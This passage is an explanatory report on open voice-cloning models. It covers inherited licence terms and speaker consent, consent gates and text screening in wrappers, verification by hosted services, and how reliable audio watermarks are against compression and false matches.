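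Responsible AI licences (RAILs) standardise such clauses. A typical RAIL lists forbidden uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to impose the same list on the recipient. In the university example, the hobbyist would have to hold the call centre to the list through a separate contract. This is the best available way to bind the third person in the chain, but it works only if everyone in between complies. If the hobbyist drops the terms, he is in breach, but the call centre still hasn't agreed to anything.

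### Terms that come with the ingredients

Inherited terms are conditions that a developer takes on from the material used to make a model. The material may be a base model, a software library or a collection of recordings, and the legal link is stronger for some of these than for others.

The case for inherited terms is strongest for a base model, because a fine-tune is an altered copy of the original weights. Arata and Kurihara (2026), in *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report*, built their voice-cloning model on T5Gemma, a Google language model with 4 billion parameters released under the Gemma Terms of Use. These terms allow commercial use but forbid a list of purposes, and they require anyone who distributes a derivative to pass the restrictions on, much as a RAIL does. Arata and Kurihara then trained the model on about 170,000 hours of speech, partly from public-domain audiobooks and partly from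 Emilia, a dataset of online audio released for non-commercial research. A company that wants to use T5Gemma-TTS therefore has to check which uses Google's terms forbid and whether Emilia's terms allow any commercial use. Arata and Kurihara leave these checks to users, who are "responsible for ensuring compliance with these upstream licenses".

Of the terms a model might inherit, those from training data are the least certain to apply. A finished model does not normally contain playable copies of the recordings, and courts have not settled when training on protected recordings requires permission. If a copyright exception already allows the training, the developer does not need the dataset licence's permission, and its non-commercial condition may never apply. Developers often follow the condition anyway. The F5-TTS code is under the MIT licence, but its developers released the weights under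 CC BY-NC because they had trained the model on the Emilia dataset.

To avoid F5-TTS's ban on commercial use, mrfakename retrained the same architecture on permissively licensed data, using computing time donated by Hugging Face. The resulting model, OpenF5, supports only English and is released under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. Its licence does not ban impersonation either, since the F5-TTS restriction did not address harm.

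Many systems use more datasets and components. The table lists some of those in *StyleStream 2.0*, with the terms its developers record for each.

| Ingredient | What it does in StyleStream 2.0 | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Emilia, English part | Trains the network that generates the converted voice | CC BY-NC 4.0; copyright in the audio stays with its owners |
| CapSpeech | Trains the control of voices by text | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
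| VoxProfile classifiers | Fill in missing labels for age, accent and so on | Open RAIL; no commercial, clinical, surveillance or privacy-invasive use |
| CosyVoice3 | Generates pairs of training examples | Apache 2.0 |
| HuBERT | Helps extract what the speaker is saying | Apache 2.0 for the weights |
| WavLM | Helps extract how the target voice sounds | CC BY-SA 3.0 and the terms of Microsoft's UniSpeech project |

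According to the note on Emilia, copyright in the audio remains with its original owners, so the people who compiled the dataset can license their own work on it but not the recordings. A developer who complies with CC BY-NC therefore has permission from the compilers but perhaps not from the podcasters. WavLM poses a smaller problem because its licence, CC BY-SA, does not let a redistributor add restrictions. The planned ban on impersonation could therefore cover the parts that the Berkeley researchers trained, but not an unchanged copy of WavLM shipped with them.

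Software libraries have their own licence terms. Many speech packages use eSpeak NG, a program that turns written words into phonemes, which is licensed under version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL). The GPL allows commercial use, but anyone who distributes a program that incorporates GPL code must offer the source of the whole program under the GPL. *Kokoro 82M* describes a model with Apache-licensed weights that people can use "anywhere from production environments to personal projects", but the usual instructions for running Kokoro also install eSpeak NG. Someone who runs both on a server has no GPL duties, because she distributes nothing, but if she ships them inside a phone app, she has to consider whether the app and eSpeak NG form one program. Piper, a popular offline speech engine, embeds eSpeak NG, and its developers moved the project from the MIT licence to the GPL.

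The GPL could also prevent a developer from requiring that a safeguard stay enabled. Suppose she builds a consent gate into a program that incorporates eSpeak NG, and she forbids people to distribute the program with the gate disabled. The GPL does not allow that restriction, because it gives recipients the right to modify the program and pass it on. She would have to keep the gate separate from the GPL code or drop the restriction.

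### When "Apache 2.0" promises too much

The licence shown at the top of a Hugging Face page comes from a field that the uploader fills in. Choosing "apache-2.0" there gives the uploader no new rights. If the weights derive from a model with stricter terms, those terms still apply to anyone who downloads the weights.

Canopy Labs fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.2 to make the speech model Orpheus, and labelled the result Apache 2.0. Meta's licence requires redistributors to display "Built with Llama" and to follow a usage policy that forbids, among other things, impersonating someone without consent. A company that relied only on the Apache label would miss both requirements, including the ban on impersonation, which is a common worry about speech models.

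In *Maya-1*, the hosting company FriendliAI handles a similar uncertainty more carefully, describing the speech model's licence as "Apache 2.0 in repository metadata" and directing readers to separate notes on the components. Maya-1 uses the Llama architecture, but Meta's licence would matter only if the developers started from Meta's weights, since anyone can train a network of that design from random numbers. Genpio makes this distinction explicitly, writing that it borrowed an open architecture and trained its own weights from scratch.

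A redistributor often cannot check further back than the model it started from. The developers of *loudr-1* list the sources and licences of the voices they ship, but they started from Resemble AI's Chatterbox and write that they cannot document its training data. Similarly, the developer of the example bundle has Alibaba's licence for the weights but cannot inspect the recordings Alibaba trained on. The most accurate description she can publish is that Alibaba licenses the weights under Apache 2.0 and that she has no information about the rights in the data.

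### Permission to copy a recording and permission to clone a speaker

The licences discussed so far cover rights in recordings, code and weights. A person whose voice is recorded may own none of these rights and still have an interest in what new sentences a model generates in her voice. In many places the law protects that interest separately, through rights of privacy or publicity. The Creative Commons licences explicitly exclude these rights from what they license. A licensor who is also the speaker agrees not to assert them as far as is necessary for people to use the material as licensed, but the licensor of a speech dataset is usually the university or company that compiled it.

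Two research teams drew opposite conclusions from this. For *HEAR Who Said What*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) made about 20,000 clips to train models to tell who is speaking in a conversation. They took recordings of real conversations and used VoxCPM2 to regenerate some utterances in another participant's voice. The source datasets had licences or research terms, but the team concluded that these "do not themselves constitute consent for voice cloning", and they had not asked the speakers. They therefore restrict access to the synthetic audio. Applicants must give their identity, institution and purpose, and sign an agreement that forbids redistribution, impersonation and commercial voice replication. Speakers can ask for clips in their voice to be removed, but this affects only later versions of the dataset, not copies already downloaded.

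*AudioCALM* tests voice similarity by cloning voices from two public datasets. It argues that the datasets' creators had permitted redistribution of the recordings for research, so "no consent step beyond the upstream dataset releases is required". One of the datasets, LibriTTS, contains readings by volunteers who put their audiobooks in the public domain. A volunteer who did that in 2010 agreed that anyone could copy or sell her recording, but she had no reason to consider that a program could use it to generate other speech in her voice.

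Lee and colleagues have the better argument, because permission to redistribute a recording does not show that the speaker would agree to have their voice cloned. The disagreement matters less in practice than in principle, since the AudioCALM team used the voices only to compute a score, while Lee and colleagues had thousands of invented utterances to share. A researcher who only computes a score could reasonably take fewer precautions, but the justification should be that the risk to the speakers is low, not that a dataset licence amounts to their consent.

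Commercial voice libraries raise the same question on a larger scale. Fish Audio has about two million user-submitted voices, which Dina calls both the source of the company's value and its biggest liability. A user who uploads a clip of an actor can accept Fish Audio's terms for himself but not for the actor. The Tontaube developers avoided the problem for the voices they ship by generating them with the model instead of recording people. The problem remains for clips that users supply, and the developers leave consent for those to the users.

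Consent is also limited to particular uses. Someone who lets a company train a model on her phone calls so that it learns a Southern accent has not necessarily agreed to let anyone reproduce her own voice. Even if a speaker consents to cloning, the copyright owner of the recording may still be able to block it. A careful user of the example bundle therefore needs the speaker's consent to cloning, the copyright owner's permission and the licence for the model.

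### Are use restrictions worth having?

One argument for use restrictions is that companies are more likely to notice them. Company lawyers read licences before they read model pages, so a clause against cloning voices without consent forces a decision that a paragraph of advice does not. The clause can influence the large group of users between honest companies, which would follow the advice anyway, and fraudsters, who would ignore both. For example, a start-up that plans a celebrity-greetings app may have persuaded itself that its product is harmless fun. Cloning a voice without fraud may be legal in some countries, so the clause may be the only rule that forbids what the start-up plans to do.

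A restriction can also give the publisher grounds to act. She can write to the start-up, ask a host to take down its copy of the model, or sue. How much this helps depends on whether copyright protects weights, which is uncertain, and on whether a court would treat impersonation as infringement or only as a breach of contract. It also depends on the publisher being willing to act. Coqui announced in January 2024 that it was shutting down, but people still use its XTTS v2 model, which Arata and Kurihara chose as a baseline for their 2026 tests. Companies can no longer buy commercial rights from Coqui, and nobody is likely to pursue one that uses the model without them. The person whose voice was cloned usually cannot sue under the licence, because she isn't a party to it.

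The main objection to use restrictions is that nobody can see what people do with a model on their own computers. The AudioCALM developers "do not claim that license clauses alone are sufficient against a determined adversary", and they regard detection and provenance tools as a necessary complement. This is a good reason not to count a clause as a safeguard against organised fraud, but a weaker reason to leave it out. Most contract terms have the same limitation, and identifiable businesses still tend to follow them.

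Restrictions make models harder to combine. Prompt-Pirate's *comfytts-models* collects many speech models in one repository with a table of their licences, and leaves out a model whose licence has a revenue cap. Anyone who merges models or ships several in one product has to comply with every set of terms, which is harder when developers write their own clauses and define impersonation slightly differently. Standard texts such as the RAIL family would help if developers agreed on one, but so far speech developers mostly write their own.

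Open-source advocates also object on principle. The Open Source Initiative prohibits restrictions on fields of endeavour partly because each author would otherwise ban something different, and partly because somebody has to decide what a ban means. A clause against imitating a real person without consent would prohibit scams, but as written it would also prohibit a comedian from voicing the prime minister in a sketch. Drafters can narrow the clause to deceptive uses, but it would then allow a man to clone his father's voice, or a start-up to offer celebrity voices, without consent.

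The two sides are closest on norms. Supporters hope that if enough licences require consent, asking for it will become ordinary practice, as crediting a photographer has. Opponents answer that when people routinely ignore a norm, they learn to ignore licences. There is little evidence on either claim. The open-source rule does not prevent developers from trying to establish the norm, since it only determines which licences may be called open source. A developer can restrict her model and not call it open source, as the Tontaube developers do.

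## Governance steps a wrapper can add

The wrapper in the example bundle receives the reference clip and the text, decides whether to call Alibaba's cloning function, and gets the finished audio before the user does. It has no access to the user's reasons or to what happens to the audio later. Once called, the model will read any text in any voice.

A complete wrapper would identify the user, check the speaker's consent, screen the text, generate the speech, label the audio and record the event. For example, a podcast producer might use it to correct a wrong year in an interview with a clone of the guest's voice, with the guest's consent and without another recording session. A fraudster who wanted the guest's voice for a call to the guest's mother would go through the same six steps.

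### Identifying the user

At a minimum, an operator can ask for an email address, but anyone can set one up in a minute under a false name. Consumer Reports, an American consumer non-profit, wants voice-cloning companies to collect credit card details as well. Brookman (2025), in *Statement of Justin Brookman*, told a US Senate subcommittee that companies could then trace fraudulent audio to a particular user. Requiring a card deters casual pranksters and gives the operator someone to ban. It does little against criminals with stolen card details, and it excludes honest users who have no card or don't want to give a voice company their name.

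Users are harder to identify when their requests arrive through another developer's app. Speechify sells synthetic speech to developers, and a thousand people using one podcast editor look to it like a single customer. Its changelog (Speechify, 2026) lists a new optional `safety_identifier`, a code that the app attaches for each of its users so that Speechify can block one of them instead of the entire app. This works only if the app's developer sends the code.

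Speechify also refuses voice-cloning requests from some jurisdictions, based on the IP address that sends them. If an app passes requests through its own server, the check applies to the server's location rather than the user's.

### The voice consent gate

A wrapper can require stated consent, where the user declares that the speaker agreed, usually by ticking a box, or verified consent, where the speaker supplies something the system can check, usually a recording. Ticking a box takes the user one second. The box stops people who had not thought about permission, and perhaps some who dislike lying in writing, but it does not stop fraudsters.

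Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) includes demonstration code for a "voice consent gate", which checks for spoken consent before cloning a voice. For each session, a language model writes two new sentences for the speaker to read aloud. One gives consent and names the cloning model. The other is about an everyday topic, such as the weather, and adds vowels and consonants that the consent sentence may lack, because a cloning model copies a voice better from varied sounds. A speech recogniser transcribes the recording, and if the transcript matches the sentences, the gate passes the same recording to the cloning model as its reference clip.

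Using one recording both to prove consent and to clone the voice ties the consent to the voice. If the fraudster reads the sentences himself, the system clones his own voice. To clone the guest's voice, he needs a recording of the guest saying those sentences, and no old interview will contain them because the language model has only just written them.

Someone who wants to clone a speaker's voice could try to trick her into reading the sentences, for example by pretending to test a microphone. That is harder than getting her to chat for ten seconds, because she learns from the sentence she reads that somebody wants to clone her voice. One reader of the Hugging Face post preferred this to an innocent-sounding request to say something for a ringtone.

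The gate's developers admit that someone could generate the required sentences with another speech model. The fraudster would take a few seconds of the guest's voice from the podcast, use a cloning model with no gate to generate the sentences, and play them into the gated model. Hugging Face recommends accepting audio only from a microphone, not from an uploaded file, which prevents the simplest version of the attack. But the fraudster can still hold a loudspeaker to the microphone or use software that makes a file appear to the computer as a live microphone.

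A fraudster who can do this already has a working clone of the guest, so he gains little by passing the gate unless the model behind it is much better than his own. The gate therefore protects the guest mainly from people who have no other cloning tool. A company can also use the gate to keep its own product out of the fraud.

The guest agreed only to have one year corrected, but the demonstration lets the producer type anything once the gate is open. A developer could have the consent sentence state the purpose as well, though someone would still have to check that the text matches it.

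For honest users, the main drawback is that the speaker has to be present. The producer can't fix the sentence while her guest is asleep, and a man who wants to hear his late father read a story can't pass the check at all. Speech recognisers also make more mistakes with impaired speech, so the check will tend to reject people who are already losing their voices and have one of the best reasons to clone them.

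### Speaker matching and live reading

Hugging Face suggests a variant in which the speaker consents to cloning from other recordings, such as interviews already online. The consent recording and the reference clip are then separate files, and the basic gate does not check that they come from the same person. The developers say that comparing the speaker embeddings of the two voices could improve this.

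The Turkish speech service Alania-2 already makes such a comparison. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a check in which the speaker reads a random Turkish sentence aloud in the browser. The system draws the sentence from about three million combinations and allows 15 minutes for the reading. A recogniser must find the right words, and the reading's embedding must score at least 0.45 for similarity to that of the uploaded recordings, where 1 means the two point in the same direction. In a live trial, a different person's reading scored 0.20, and the system rejected it within three seconds.

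Saygili and colleagues report that this pass mark rejects 0.5% of genuine readings and accepts 0.45% of impostors. They tested 13 speakers, using 84 pairs of recordings from the same person and 2,460 pairs from different people. The 84 pairs are little evidence for the 0.5% figure, since a single wrong rejection would already be 1.2%. The 0.45% figure is better supported, but it covers only impostors speaking in their own voices.

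A synthetic reading is much harder for the consent check to catch. The same team measured how closely Alania-2's clones resembled new recordings of the real speaker. Clones made from a short clip scored about 0.65, and clones with extra training scored 0.77. If the check measures similarity the same way, both would pass comfortably. To prevent this, the developers' service refuses to synthesise any sentence that is waiting for a reading, but they cannot stop someone from generating it with VoxCPM2 on their own computer.

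Speaker matching catches a producer who records her own consent but uploads someone else's interview. Requiring the speaker to read a new sentence within a time limit blocks old and spliced recordings. Neither check proves that a live person is speaking. An operator could run a synthetic-speech detector on the consent recording, but such detectors make mistakes, and a false positive would amount to accusing a real speaker of faking her own voice.

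### Screening the text

After confirming the guest's consent, the wrapper can check the sentence the producer wants spoken. Brookman asks companies to block phrases common in scams, which he calls semantic guardrails. Some scripts should be easy to catch. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared, describes testing Speechify with four such scripts: a delivery firm asking for card details, a boss who needs gift cards, a threatening call from the tax office, and a crying grandchild who needs $5,000 for bail. According to the complaint, the service read all four aloud in cloned and ready-made voices.

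A better filter would have stopped those four, but it would have trouble with "Mum, it's me, I've lost my phone, ring me on this number", which is a common opening for a fraud and also something people's children say. Fraudsters can also split a script into parts. Speechify has a connection for text that arrives in pieces, which speaks and moderates each sentence as a separate request. A filter that checks sentences one at a time may pass every part of a fraudulent script.

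Screening scripts can also block honest users by mistake. A bank needs recordings of fraudulent calls to train its staff to recognise fraud, and a crime novelist needs a kidnapper's ransom demand read aloud. An operator can let such customers appeal to a person, who then has to read their scripts.

Some companies also screen the voice by comparing the reference clip with a list of well-known people, as ElevenLabs does under its "no-go voices" policy. Such screening could have blocked the cloned Joe Biden voice that told New Hampshire voters not to vote in January 2024, but a list of politicians doesn't protect a podcast guest. In letters published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan asked ElevenLabs for three counts that would be more useful than any description of the filter: how many attempts at these voices it had detected, how many it had stopped in real time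 and how many had succeeded.

### Generating and labelling the audio

At the fourth step, when the wrapper calls the model, an operator can limit how much speech each account generates. This hinders both someone who wants to make ten thousand robocalls and someone narrating a long audiobook. It does little to stop a fraudster who calls one victim, since that takes less than a minute of audio.

Before delivering the generated audio, the wrapper can add a watermark to the sound or a label to the file. Alania-2 puts its notice in the web response headers, which are metadata sent to the customer's program with the audio. Someone who plays the saved clip won't normally see this notice. The developers acknowledge that they don't yet watermark the audio.

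A label helps people who examine a clip later, such as a journalist with a leaked recording, if they have access to the detector. Speechify offers a public check that needs no account and shows only whether a clip carries its watermark. A label does not prevent a phone scam, because the person answering the call isn't running a detector.

An inaudible mark would not disrupt the podcast producer's interview, but a spoken announcement that the voice is synthetic would be awkward in the middle of it and worse in a film. Partnership on AI's *How Respeecher enables creative uses of its voice-cloning technology while preventing misuse* describes this problem as the greatest obstacle for Respeecher, a start-up that clones voices for creative work and otherwise relies on consent and content moderation.

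### Logs and the voices in them

The last step is to log each request. A useful entry records the time, the account, the voice, the text and the consent that covered it. Logging doesn't block misuse when the request is made, but police can ask for the log, and an operator can search it for other victims of the same account. It also helps a producer whose guest later forgets that she agreed.

The log entry concerns two people, and the guest may never have dealt with the company. If the log includes the consent recording, it holds a clean sample of her voice, often next to her full name. Hugging Face's gate relies on the consent sentence being long enough to clone a voice from. If a company keeps such recordings of a million speakers to prevent fraud, it therefore has a collection that a fraudster would pay for.

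Speechify keeps the speaker's recording as the consent record for the voice, and stores voices and logs in the United States even if a customer has the speech generated in Europe. PatientDesk AI, the company behind Alania-2, asks for separate consent to the biometric comparison, computes the embeddings in memory without storing them, deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training and keeps customers' voice data in the European Union. Deleting recordings protects speakers if the company's systems are breached, but leaves the company with less evidence if a speaker later denies having consented.

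One compromise is for the company to keep the result of the check and a hash of the recording (a short code calculated from the file), while the producer keeps the recording. If a dispute arises, the producer supplies the file, and the company can use the hash to confirm that it checked the same one.

A developer who adds speaker matching to make cloning safer may take on privacy duties she did not have when she only asked users to tick a box. European data protection law gives special protection to biometric data that a company processes to identify someone, and Illinois requires a written release before a company collects a voiceprint. She also needs to say whether she will train on the recordings. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* reports that some of the companies Consumer Reports examined in 2025 reserved the right to train on customers' voice data or share it, although a few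 said they were more careful in practice than their policies required.

### Hosted services since 2025

For that examination, published in March 2025, Consumer Reports chose six companies that hosted free or cheap cloning tools and had a range of safeguards. The researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio and succeeded easily with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which asked only for a ticked box or a similar statement. Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo and Descript let people open an account with only a name and an email address, though Descript had the best consent check of the six.

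Other accounts of the study list five companies instead of four, adding Resemble AI, which did have a technical check. NBC Miami reports that the check required a live recording and that the researchers got round it by playing a clip from a computer. Descript required a specific consent statement, which was hard to fake without another cloning service. Consumer Reports picked the companies for variety, so four out of six is not a measure of how common ticked boxes were across the market.

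Speechify has changed the most since then, at least for developers. Until September 2026, an app cloning a voice could send the speaker's name and email address as proof of consent. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* sets out the new procedure. The app first requests a single-use phrase that soon expires. The speaker reads it aloud, and the app sends the recording with the voice sample. Speechify checks the words and rejects the request if the reader isn't the person in the sample. The company switched off the old route for everyone on 23 September, with much less than its usual twelve months' notice, because it considered cloning without a check "a safety liability". Existing clones still work, including any made without the speaker's knowledge.

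The Consumer Federation of America filed its complaint on 27 July, and Speechify announced the switch-off on 13 August. The change may not have been a response to the complaint, because the students tested Speechify's websites and the new procedure applies to the interface for developers. The students allege that Speechify Studio showed users a script to read aloud but accepted a recording of something else. A script offers no protection unless a speech recogniser checks the recording against it, and an unchecked script may be worse than a tick box because users assume that somebody is checking.

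Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS can copy a voice from a 30-second sample. Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*, reports that users must supply spoken consent from the voice's owner, which the system compares with the sample before creating the voice. Google puts its SynthID watermark in every clip. It also adds C2PA content credentials, a signed record of where a file came from, to clips that use a copied voice.

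Alania-2 verifies consent for only one of its two kinds of clone. A "professional" clone, for which the company trains a small adapter on one to five minutes of speech, requires the live reading and the speaker match. An "instant" clone requires 3 to 30 seconds of audio and a statement that the speaker agreed. The developers understandably put the stricter check on the closer copy, but a fraudster on a poor phone line doesn't need the closer copy. They list the missing check among the system's gaps, along with the lack of a watermark and of a specific policy on public figures, and plan to extend live verification to instant clones.

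### The same wrapper on a server and in a download

Speechify, Google and PatientDesk AI run these checks on computers that their customers can't access. The developer of the example bundle could do the same by hosting her model, or she could publish the wrapper's source code with the weights, as she intends to. The table assumes the same code in both cases, with a sign-in and a text filter added so that the bundle covers every step.

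| Step | On her server | As source code on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the user | She can refuse, limit or ban an account | The program can ask for a name, but nobody checks the answer |
| Check consent | She issues the sentence, judges the reading and keeps the result | Guides an honest user, who could also forge the result |
| Screen the text | Users don't see the rules, and she can change them overnight | Users can read the rules and try wordings until one passes |
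| Label the audio | Users receive only labelled audio | Marks the output of users who leave the label on |
| Record the event | She holds the log, with the duties that brings | The user holds the log and can edit it |

Only the server version of the consent check remains effective against a user who wants to evade it, because one party issues a fresh consent sentence and another has to answer. A fraudster who runs the check on his own laptop controls both sides. Without deleting any code, he can restart the program until it picks a convenient sentence, take a week over the reading, or change the clock if there is a time limit.

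Updates differ in the same way. Speechify could withdraw stated consent from all its customers on the same day. If the bundle's developer finds a flaw in her gate, she can publish a repaired version, but existing copies of the old one will keep working.

The downloaded wrapper is still mostly effective for the podcast producer, as long as she wants its safeguards. It reminds her to ask her guest for consent, gives the guest a clear sentence to agree to, marks the corrected audio and leaves a record that both of them can keep. It does all this without sending either voice to a company.

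The consent gate in the published code can also become enforceable again further downstream. If a radio station installs the bundle on its own server and gives forty journalists access through a web page, the station decides who may sign in, its server issues the consent sentences, and the journalists have no access to the weights. Like Speechify's customers, they cannot skip the gate, although the station's system administrator still could.

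## Watermarks in synthetic speech

When the podcast producer sends her corrected interview to a radio station, the consent gate and the usage log stay on her computer. The watermark is the only part of the example bundle included in the audio file. Anyone with the matching detector can check the file, even years later, for signs that a program generated the speech.

### How a watermark works

Most current audio watermarks use two neural networks. An embedder adds a very quiet signal to speech, and a detector estimates whether a recording contains that signal. Developers train the two together. In each round, the embedder adds the signal to a clip, the training program damages the clip, for instance by adding noise, and the detector checks the damaged clip for the signal. The program then adjusts both networks to make the signal harder to hear and easier to detect. *PerTh Multimodal* (Meade,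 2026) describes how the voice company Resemble AI tests its watermark against each type of damage during training and trains more on the types that cause the most errors.

Developers keep the mark inaudible by using auditory masking, in which people don't notice a quiet sound if a louder one is close to it in pitch and time. But MP3 and similar formats save space by discarding sounds that listeners won't miss, and *Audio Codec Augmentation for Robust Collaborative Watermarking of Speech Synthesis* (2024) points out that watermarking methods often use similar models of hearing to decide where to put the mark. Compression can therefore remove it, so Resemble AI puts its mark in the low frequencies, where removing it would also damage the speech.

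Making a watermark less audible, more robust or able to carry more information usually makes it worse in the other respects. *GAMW* (2026) compares five methods on speech from the CosyVoice2 model, using PESQ, a measure of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.6. SilentCipher scored highest, at 4.57, but its detector recovered only 87% of the hidden message even from unaltered audio. The other four methods recovered the whole message and scored between 3.85 and 4.37. Designing a watermark to survive neural codecs such as DAC can reduce quality further. The one in *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* (2026), which was designed to do this, scored 3.03, against 4.37 for the widely used AudioSeal.

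A watermark's payload is the information it carries. A zero-bit watermark is either present or absent, while a multi-bit watermark also carries a number, which could identify a model version or a customer. Resemble AI offers both kinds, and Meade says the 16-bit version is much less robust. Under some conditions, its detector reads fewer than 80% of the bits correctly.

*Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024) introduced AudioSeal, and researchers still compare new methods with it. Earlier detectors gave one answer for an entire clip. AudioSeal's detector scores every moment of a recording, so if a producer used synthetic speech to correct a year in an hour-long interview, it could identify that year as the only synthetic part. The detector needs a single pass through the audio, and *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025)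 reports that it is up to a hundred times as fast as earlier detectors. The watermark can also carry 16 bits of data without becoming harder to detect.

That precision helps only if people look at the individual scores. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) counted a clip as marked if AudioSeal flagged at least 80% of it. That threshold is sensible for short clips but would miss one corrected word in an interview.

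### Detection as a statistical test

Suppose the example bundle's watermark carries a 16-bit identifier. In an unmarked recording, each bit that the detector reads should be 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. All 16 bits will match the developer's identifier by chance in one of every 65,536 (2^16) clips on average, or about 15 in a million.

A rule requiring all 16 bits to match would miss many marked clips, because the detector sometimes misreads a bit. Meade puts the chance of reading each bit correctly at just over 97% under ideal conditions. The first three rows of the table are his figures, and the last row comes from the same calculation with that chance set at exactly 97%.

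| Bits that must match | Marked clips found | Unmarked clips flagged by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 16 | 99.9% | About 1% |
| 14 of 16 | 98.9% | About 0.2% |
| 15 of 16 | 91.8% | About 0.03% |
| 16 of 16 | 61% | About 0.0015% |

Resemble AI recommends requiring 13 matching bits by default and 14 for legal evidence. But if processing reduces the accuracy to 80% per bit, a threshold of 13 detects only about 60% of marked clips. Shorter messages can tolerate fewer wrong bits before chance matches become common. *Efficient Speech Watermarking for Speech Synthesis via Progressive Knowledge Distillation* (2025) counts a clip as marked if at least 7 of 8 bits match, which random bits would do 3.5% of the time.

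False matches also become more likely when a developer uses the payload to identify people. If she gave each of 1,000 customers a different 16-bit identifier, an unmarked clip would exactly match one of them about 1.5% of the time, and she might blame a customer for a genuine recording. If she issued all 65,536 identifiers, every unmarked clip would match a customer. She would need a longer message, or a separate test for whether a clip is watermarked, as AudioSeal has.

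All these chance rates assume that unmarked speech produces random bits, which a developer has to check on real recordings. Kazempourradi and colleagues, who had 46 audio clips, calculate that showing a detector's false-alarm rate is below one in 1,000 would take 3,688 independent recordings with no false alarms.

### Marking during generation or through the weights

AudioSeal and Resemble AI's PerTh add a watermark to finished audio. The developer of the example bundle can watermark its output in the same way without changing Alibaba's weights, and the same embedder will work with almost any speech model.

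A program can also create the mark while it generates the speech. In one common design, a secret key divides the audio tokens into favoured and unfavoured ones, and the program picks favoured tokens slightly more often than chance. The detector converts a recording back into tokens and counts how many are favoured. A few seconds of speech contain enough tokens to show the pattern, although no single token does. *Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026) applies a token-based mark to several models, including CosyVoice3 and Spark-TTS. Detection is harder because converting tokens to audio and back rarely gives exactly the same tokens, particularly after compression.

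*NeuMark-Native* (2026) instead places the mark in the compressed representation that the decoder turns into sound. Its developers train only the watermarking parts and leave the speech model unchanged, so they can adapt the mark to other models that use a compatible codec.

Finally, a developer can train the speech model, or just its decoder, so that everything it generates carries the mark. P2Mark does this with the weights of the vocoder, the network that produces the waveform. The mark remains if someone rewrites the inference code, though retraining the weights may remove it.

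### Metadata and model fingerprints

A watermark is part of the sound, whereas metadata, such as the C2PA credentials that Google adds to copied voices, is attached to the file. A C2PA signature depends on the file's exact bytes, so saving the clip in another format or uploading it to a platform can invalidate or remove the record. A watermark may survive the conversion, and its payload can serve as a lookup key for a copy of the lost record. There is good reason to use both, because metadata can hold far more detail than a 16-bit watermark payload.

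Model fingerprints are instead meant to identify the model behind a hosted service. *TTS-Guard* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for companies that suspect someone of selling access to their stolen model. The company very slightly alters a recording of one speaker so that its model copies a second speaker's voice instead. It tunes the alteration on fine-tuned, quantised and otherwise modified versions of the model, so that it should also work on a disguised copy, and tunes it to have no such effect on unrelated models. The company then sends the recording to the suspected service with a series of random texts and compares the voice that comes back with both speakers' voices.

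On five speech systems, a copied model gave the expected voice in 96.4% of single queries, and an unrelated model did so in 5.8%. Combining 20 queries reduced the false accusation rate only to 4.7%, but combining 40 reduced it to at most 0.5%.

The owner can't use this test on a suspicious voicemail, because it requires access to the model so that she can send it a recording. Fish Audio might use the test to find unlicensed hosts of Drama 3. It would be of little use for Qwen3-TTS, which anyone may host.

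### PerTh in Chatterbox and BanglaBox

Resemble AI presented the PerTh watermark in *Neural Speech Watermarker* (2023) and later included it in Chatterbox, a family of MIT-licensed cloning models. It is on by default even for people who run Chatterbox on their own computers. According to Jin's *Chatterbox Multilingual v3* (2026), the program adds PerTh at the final stage of speech generation. The mark shows that Chatterbox generated the audio but doesn't identify the model version or the user. Anyone can check a file with the short script in Resemble AI's *Chatterbox TTS*, which prints 1 if it finds the mark and 0 if it doesn't.

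Resemble AI advertises nearly 100% detection of its watermark after MP3 compression and common edits. But Meade acknowledges that pitch shifting, low-pass filtering, added noise and the removal of narrow frequency bands consistently weakened the original version. The company has since rebuilt the watermark and offers the new version through an online service.

Kazempourradi and colleagues also found weaknesses in PerTh. After MP3 compression, the detector found 83.3% of the marks in the worst group of clips. It also flagged two of 46 unmarked clips (4.3%), a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 15%. A rate of 4.3% would be far too high for a platform that checks millions of genuine recordings.

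In *BanglaBox*, Ahmed, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) adapted Chatterbox to the Bangla spoken in Bangladesh, using 520 hours of recordings. They retrained only the part that turns text into speech tokens and left the speaker encoder and the decoder unchanged. They write that their fine-tune "inherits" PerTh and that every generated waveform receives the watermark.

BanglaBox inherits the watermark through its program, which runs PerTh, a separate network, after the decoder. Retraining an earlier stage therefore doesn't affect the watermark. But the new weights contain no watermark, so someone who loads them in a program without PerTh gets unmarked speech.

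A downstream developer can choose to keep the watermark in a new program. SceneWorks, which publishes *perth-implicit*, wrote its own version of PerTh for its Chatterbox software and converted Resemble AI's watermarking weights to work with it. PerTh's MIT licence allowed this but did not require it.

Resemble AI stopped selling speech synthesis in August 2026. Chatterbox remains online as an archive without support or updates, so people who rely on its watermark can't expect the company to fix it in that archive.

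### How well marks survive ordinary handling

Ordinary compression does little damage to the better watermarks. Kazempourradi and colleagues prepared 40 speech clips and six pieces of music at three sampling rates, then applied ten changes, including MP3 and AAC compression, added noise, and conversion to the telephone's 8 kHz sampling rate and back. After MP3 compression, the detectors for AudioSeal and another watermark, WavMark, still read nearly every bit correctly, and AudioSeal gave the best overall balance. In the main test, the team aligned each compressed clip with the original before reading the mark, which a journalist with only a leaked copy could not do.

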